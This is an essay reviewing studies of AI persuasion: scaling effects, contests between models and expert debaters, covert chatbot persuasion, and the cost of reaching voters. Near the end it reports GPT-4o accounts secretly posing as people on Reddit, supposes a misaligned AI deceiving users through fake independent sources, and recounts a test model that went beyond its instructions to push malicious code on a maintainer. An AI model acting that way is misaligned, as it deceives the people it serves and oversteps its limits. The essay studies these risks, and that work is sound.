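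The automated ratings correlated well (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers, but that test covered only 198 messages, all from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The accuracy levels also look unstable. With the information prompt, GPT-4.5's accuracy was 56% in the second experiment and 72% in the third. Accuracy dropped under that prompt in both experiments, so the drop is better established than any single percentage.

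### Why the two slopes differ

The PNAS experiment found a gain of 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size, and the Science study found 1.59. These slopes measure different things, so they can't show whether scale matters less in conversation than in static messages. The Science researchers suggest it might matter more.

The PNAS slope is per tenfold increase in parameters, and the Science slope is per tenfold increase in compute. For the open models, compute is 6 × parameters × tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Developers often train larger models on more text, so compute tends to grow faster than parameter count. Llama-3.1-405B has 810 times as many parameters as Qwen1.5-0.5B but used about 5,000 times as much compute. If text grows in proportion to parameters, a model ten times larger needs 100 times the compute, and the Science slope predicts a gain of 3.2 points.

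A straight line fitted to the published results for the ten uniformly tuned models in the first experiment rises by about 2.2 points per tenfold increase in compute and about 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Both figures are probably a little high, since the researchers' own estimate for compute is 1.83, which also uses the second experiment and gives more weight to precise results. Even so, most of the gap between the two studies disappears when both measure scale in parameters.

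The remaining differences between the studies could make either slope steeper or shallower. The PNAS experiment had Americans read static messages, while the Science study had British people converse with models, and the issues differed. The PNAS experiment also included models as small as 70 million parameters, which often failed to produce a usable message. Their low scores make the fitted line steeper. The Science study started at 0.5 billion parameters, which excluded the least coherent models, although its smallest model still had no clear effect. Researchers would need to test both formats with the same range of models on the same issues to find out whether conversation benefits more from scale.

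### From the slope to points per year

Compute is the more useful measure for a forecast, because developers can keep adding it even when parameter counts stop rising. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The base-10 logarithm of 5 is 0.70, so each year brings 0.70 of a tenfold increase:

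0.70 × 1.59 points = 1.1 points per year

The uncertainty in the slope alone gives a range of 0.7 to 1.5 points. Epoch AI estimates that compute grows between fourfold and sixfold a year, and varying the growth rate within that range moves the central estimate only between 1.0 and 1.2 points.

The calculation assumes that compute keeps growing at this rate. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies may take up a much larger share of the world's AI computing power within a few years, after which their growth would depend more on growth in the total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth in training compute slowed to that rate, the gain would be 0.6 points per year.

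The estimate also assumes that the straight line continues beyond the models tested, and that the slope for all 17 models applies to new commercial ones. With the slope for developers' own models, the estimate falls to 0.2 points per year, and the interval includes zero. The extra compute would have to go into pretraining, since the slope does not cover compute used for post-training.

Finally, the calculation's least realistic assumption is that post-training and prompting stay fixed. The two versions of GPT-4o came out less than eight months apart but differ by 3.5 points, which equals about three years of gains from compute.

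## What later tests say about superhuman persuasion

Altman's forecast leaves open which humans a model has to beat, and at what. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research group Forethought, separates four levels of persuasive ability:

- the median human
- the median professional at their own work, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating
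- the peak human, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person
- genuinely superhuman persuasion, meaning clearly better than peak humans in several important respects

A model that narrowly beat the best humans at one kind of persuasion would not reach Linch's top level. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including deception, long relationships and building a mass movement as well as argument. By that definition, Linch placed the AI of September 2026 somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Tadepalli, who had much the same experiments in mind, called frontier models superhuman "on paper".

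### Models against expert humans

The most direct test compares models with skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three measured how text conversations with a median length of 14 minutes changed opinions on British policies, using much the same method as the 2025 conversation study. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or a model. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all using the earlier study's information prompt.

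The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. One group was made up of the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was made up of 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four world champions. The debaters voted on which positions to use, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

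| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

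The row for coached debaters compares them with the models in the same experiment, while the other rows use the AI average across all three experiments. Before coaching, the debaters were 6.0 points behind the models in their own experiment. They then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not significant.

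The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with an AI average of 13.9 in the first two experiments. But most people held no more than about 25 conversations, so the researchers' method pulls individual estimates strongly towards the group average and could hide a rare, exceptionally persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone were exactly as persuasive as the AI.

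On Linch's scale, this puts frontier models above the median professional at persuading strangers by text. It is less clear that they are above the peak human, because world-champion debaters train to persuade judges, aloud and against opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might have done better, as might someone the participants already knew and trusted.

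### Models held to human speed

The debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage in some conversations by prompting the models to write about 51 words per reply and delaying each reply by about 92 seconds. The models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The number of fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

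In the 24-model experiment, every model was asked for about 200 words, so none could win by writing much more than the others. In the contest, the models beat the best humans by writing more and faster, which small models can do too. Models can therefore out-persuade experts even if extra parameters add little, so the contest is not evidence against diminishing returns. Even when slowed, the models matched the strongest group of humans and did about 5 points better than random laypeople had done in the first experiment.

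Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead largely to the number of claims it makes. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers slowed the models, participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

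But the number of claims cannot be the whole explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed models made 12 and were no more persuasive. The models' effect was 4.2 points larger when they made 37 claims than when they made 12. If the same proportional increase in claims always added as much, the slowed models should have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points.

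More facts don't always help, either. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied why conversations with a chatbot reduce belief in conspiracy theories, using two experiments with 2,193 Americans. The effect did not weaken when they halved the length of the replies or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they instructed the model to persuade without facts or arguments. Participants had already written down why they believed the theory, so the model could target the relevant facts. On a policy issue, a model may need to make many claims to include the one that matters to a particular person, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as one possible reason why making more claims is more persuasive.

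Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In the contest, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The 2025 conversation study found that larger models were more accurate, but greater accuracy adds little to persuasion if people can't detect errors.

### Donations, and what remained months later

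In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the gap of 14.7 pence is well established. Linch objects that gifts of less than a pound may be a poor guide to real donations. The canvassers also had to type their arguments.

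In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation four and a half months later.

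A lasting change of 2 points is a lot for 15 minutes of typing, and makes it unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the difference between the AI and the experts was temporary.

### Did newer models persuade better?

If persuasiveness rises with general capability, the newest models should have done best in the contest. Hackenburg and colleagues single out only Claude Opus 4.6, one of the newest, as consistently the best performer. The averages don't suggest that newer models were more persuasive in general. The AI's effect was 13.9 points across the first two experiments but about 12.9 across all three, which suggests that the models in the third did slightly worse on average. The third experiment ran about five months later and probably used newer models. The researchers found no meaningful difference between the experiments. The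 12.9-point effect is also not far above the 11.8 points that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o achieved in the earlier conversation study, even though the debaters had chosen positions they expected to argue well.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, provide a closer comparison between model generations. They ran two experiments with 19,145 Americans and seven models, and measured the share of people who took the chatbot's side of a policy question. Their percentage points therefore can't be compared directly with points on a 0 to 100 scale.

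In an August 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. The chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chatbots that argued against raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour moved opinion by 13.6 points. The minimum wage video failed to play, so the researchers used an adjusted estimate of 5.9 points from an earlier experiment. The videos represent ordinary campaigning rather than the best human persuasion. The chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words, several times more than people normally say in a minute.

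Claude models ranked highest overall and Grok 4 lowest. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability substantially increase persuasiveness, but their design cannot establish this because they compared finished commercial models that differ in size, training text and post-training, without varying any of these separately. The ranking also doesn't fit the conclusion well. Grok 4 came last even though, as Chen and colleagues mention, its maker reported a score on a broad expert-level exam about double that of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier.

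The ranking also depends on the prompt, mainly because of GPT-5. In the second experiment, GPT-5 moved opinion by 20.4 percentage points with a plain instruction to persuade but only 11.0 with the information prompt. This 9.4-point gap is larger than the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (18.7) and Grok 4 (11.8), averaged over both prompts. GPT-5 would rank first with the plain prompt alone. The other three models' results differed by only about 2 to 3 points between prompts. Claude and Grok were more persuasive with the information prompt, and Gemini was more persuasive with the plain one.

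Chen and colleagues also had a model rate 4,790 conversations for the techniques the chatbots used. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a state representative, were associated with the largest changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers had no clear link to persuasion. The calls may not have caused those changes, because a chatbot may mostly suggest action to people it has already persuaded.

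The second experiment, in November 2025, replaced three of the four models with newer ones and kept Grok 4. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

| Developer | August model → November model | Immigration | Minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4 → 19.3 | 15.9 → 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 | 20.9 → 15.2 | 14.1 → 13.6 |
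| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 19.0 → 15.8 | 11.7 → 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 → Grok 4 | 18.8 → 12.0 | 12.7 → 10.7 |

Most of the effects fell between August and November, even those of Grok 4, which had not been replaced, probably because the design changed. In August the chatbots argued the same side to everyone, including people who already agreed, whereas in November they always argued against the participant's view.

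The newer models look better when measured against Grok 4. Claude's lead over it grew from 3.6 to 7.3 points on immigration and from 3.2 to 6.0 points on the minimum wage. The Google and OpenAI models also gained on Grok 4 on both issues, and the average gain was about 3 points. This may reflect progress between generations, but the margin of error for the average gain is about 4 points on the minimum wage, where the errors are easiest to work out. Any real gain could have come from post-training as easily as from scale.

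### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all these experiments, people had a conversation meant to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third used an unmodified chatbot, but the third also had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

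Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. The open conversation's effect is close to what Chen and colleagues found on immigration, so a lack of persuasive ability probably doesn't explain why covert persuasion had a smaller effect.

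A more likely explanation is that people seldom discuss any particular economic policy with a chatbot. The experiment measures the combined effect of how often people met the arguments and how well they worked. This is the right measure of the effect on an election, but it doesn't show how far a covert argument moves someone who encounters it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations.

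### Reaching people

Tadepalli makes the same argument from events outside the laboratory. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 US midterm elections. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet they lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations drew much interest from real audiences.

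The election results are weak evidence, since many things move voters and an advertisement made with AI is not a conversation with one. The figures on attention are more telling. Tadepalli cites CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* for one campaign that had chatbots text voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied at all. Suppose that every one of them moved by 12.9 points, the AI's average effect in the contest with experts. The average change across all targeted voters would then be:

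0.017 × 12.9 points = 0.22 points

If the slope from the 2025 study held, a model trained with ten times as much compute would add 1.59 points to the effect on each person who replied, but only 0.03 points to this average. Getting 3.4% of voters to reply would add 0.22 points to the average.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise says that being persuasive is easy compared with getting people's attention. Simon cites Chen, Kalla and colleagues, who estimate in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional campaign methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but far smaller than the difference in cost between a chatbot's time and a canvasser's.

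Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them may reduce its effect further. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which this disclosure reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 British policy issues. Costello and colleagues found no such reduction for conspiracy theories, so the result may depend on the subject.

### The case that the laboratory understates the danger

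Researchers normally can't let a model lie freely to people, but a malicious user can. Linch recounts an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people ask others to challenge their opinions. The accounts posed as various people, including a trauma counsellor, and changed minds more successfully than about 98% of users. In OpenAI's test of similar arguments, human raters had placed GPT-4o at only about the 78th percentile. But the forum's users were asking for counterarguments, so the experiment doesn't resolve the point about attention.

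The strongest reply is that an AI people rely on already has their attention. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a future system that supplies much of what a person reads and hears. A lie from it would look like its usual helpful advice, and the person would already have seen the lie confirmed by several sources that seem independent but all trace back to the same AI. The essay argues that such a system could get most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning against a trusted adviser, but could not get them to believe that 1 + 1 = 3.

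Some kinds of persuasion also need only one target, so a low response rate among millions of voters is no protection against them. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports an incident during the institute's own testing in summer 2026. A model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

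The covert chatbot of Velez and colleagues is the closest test of the reply, and its effect was small. But it argued about one policy, through one channel, and only when the user raised the topic. A system that chose when to argue, or that surrounded someone with false evidence, might have a much larger effect.

In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (December 2026), Linch rates models' persuasion between professional and peak human level in the laboratory, and still between median human and professional level in the real world. Linch considers it reasonably likely that AI will significantly exceed peak human persuasion in the near future but, after recent evidence of faster AI progress, now thinks this is somewhat less likely to happen before AI research is fully automated.
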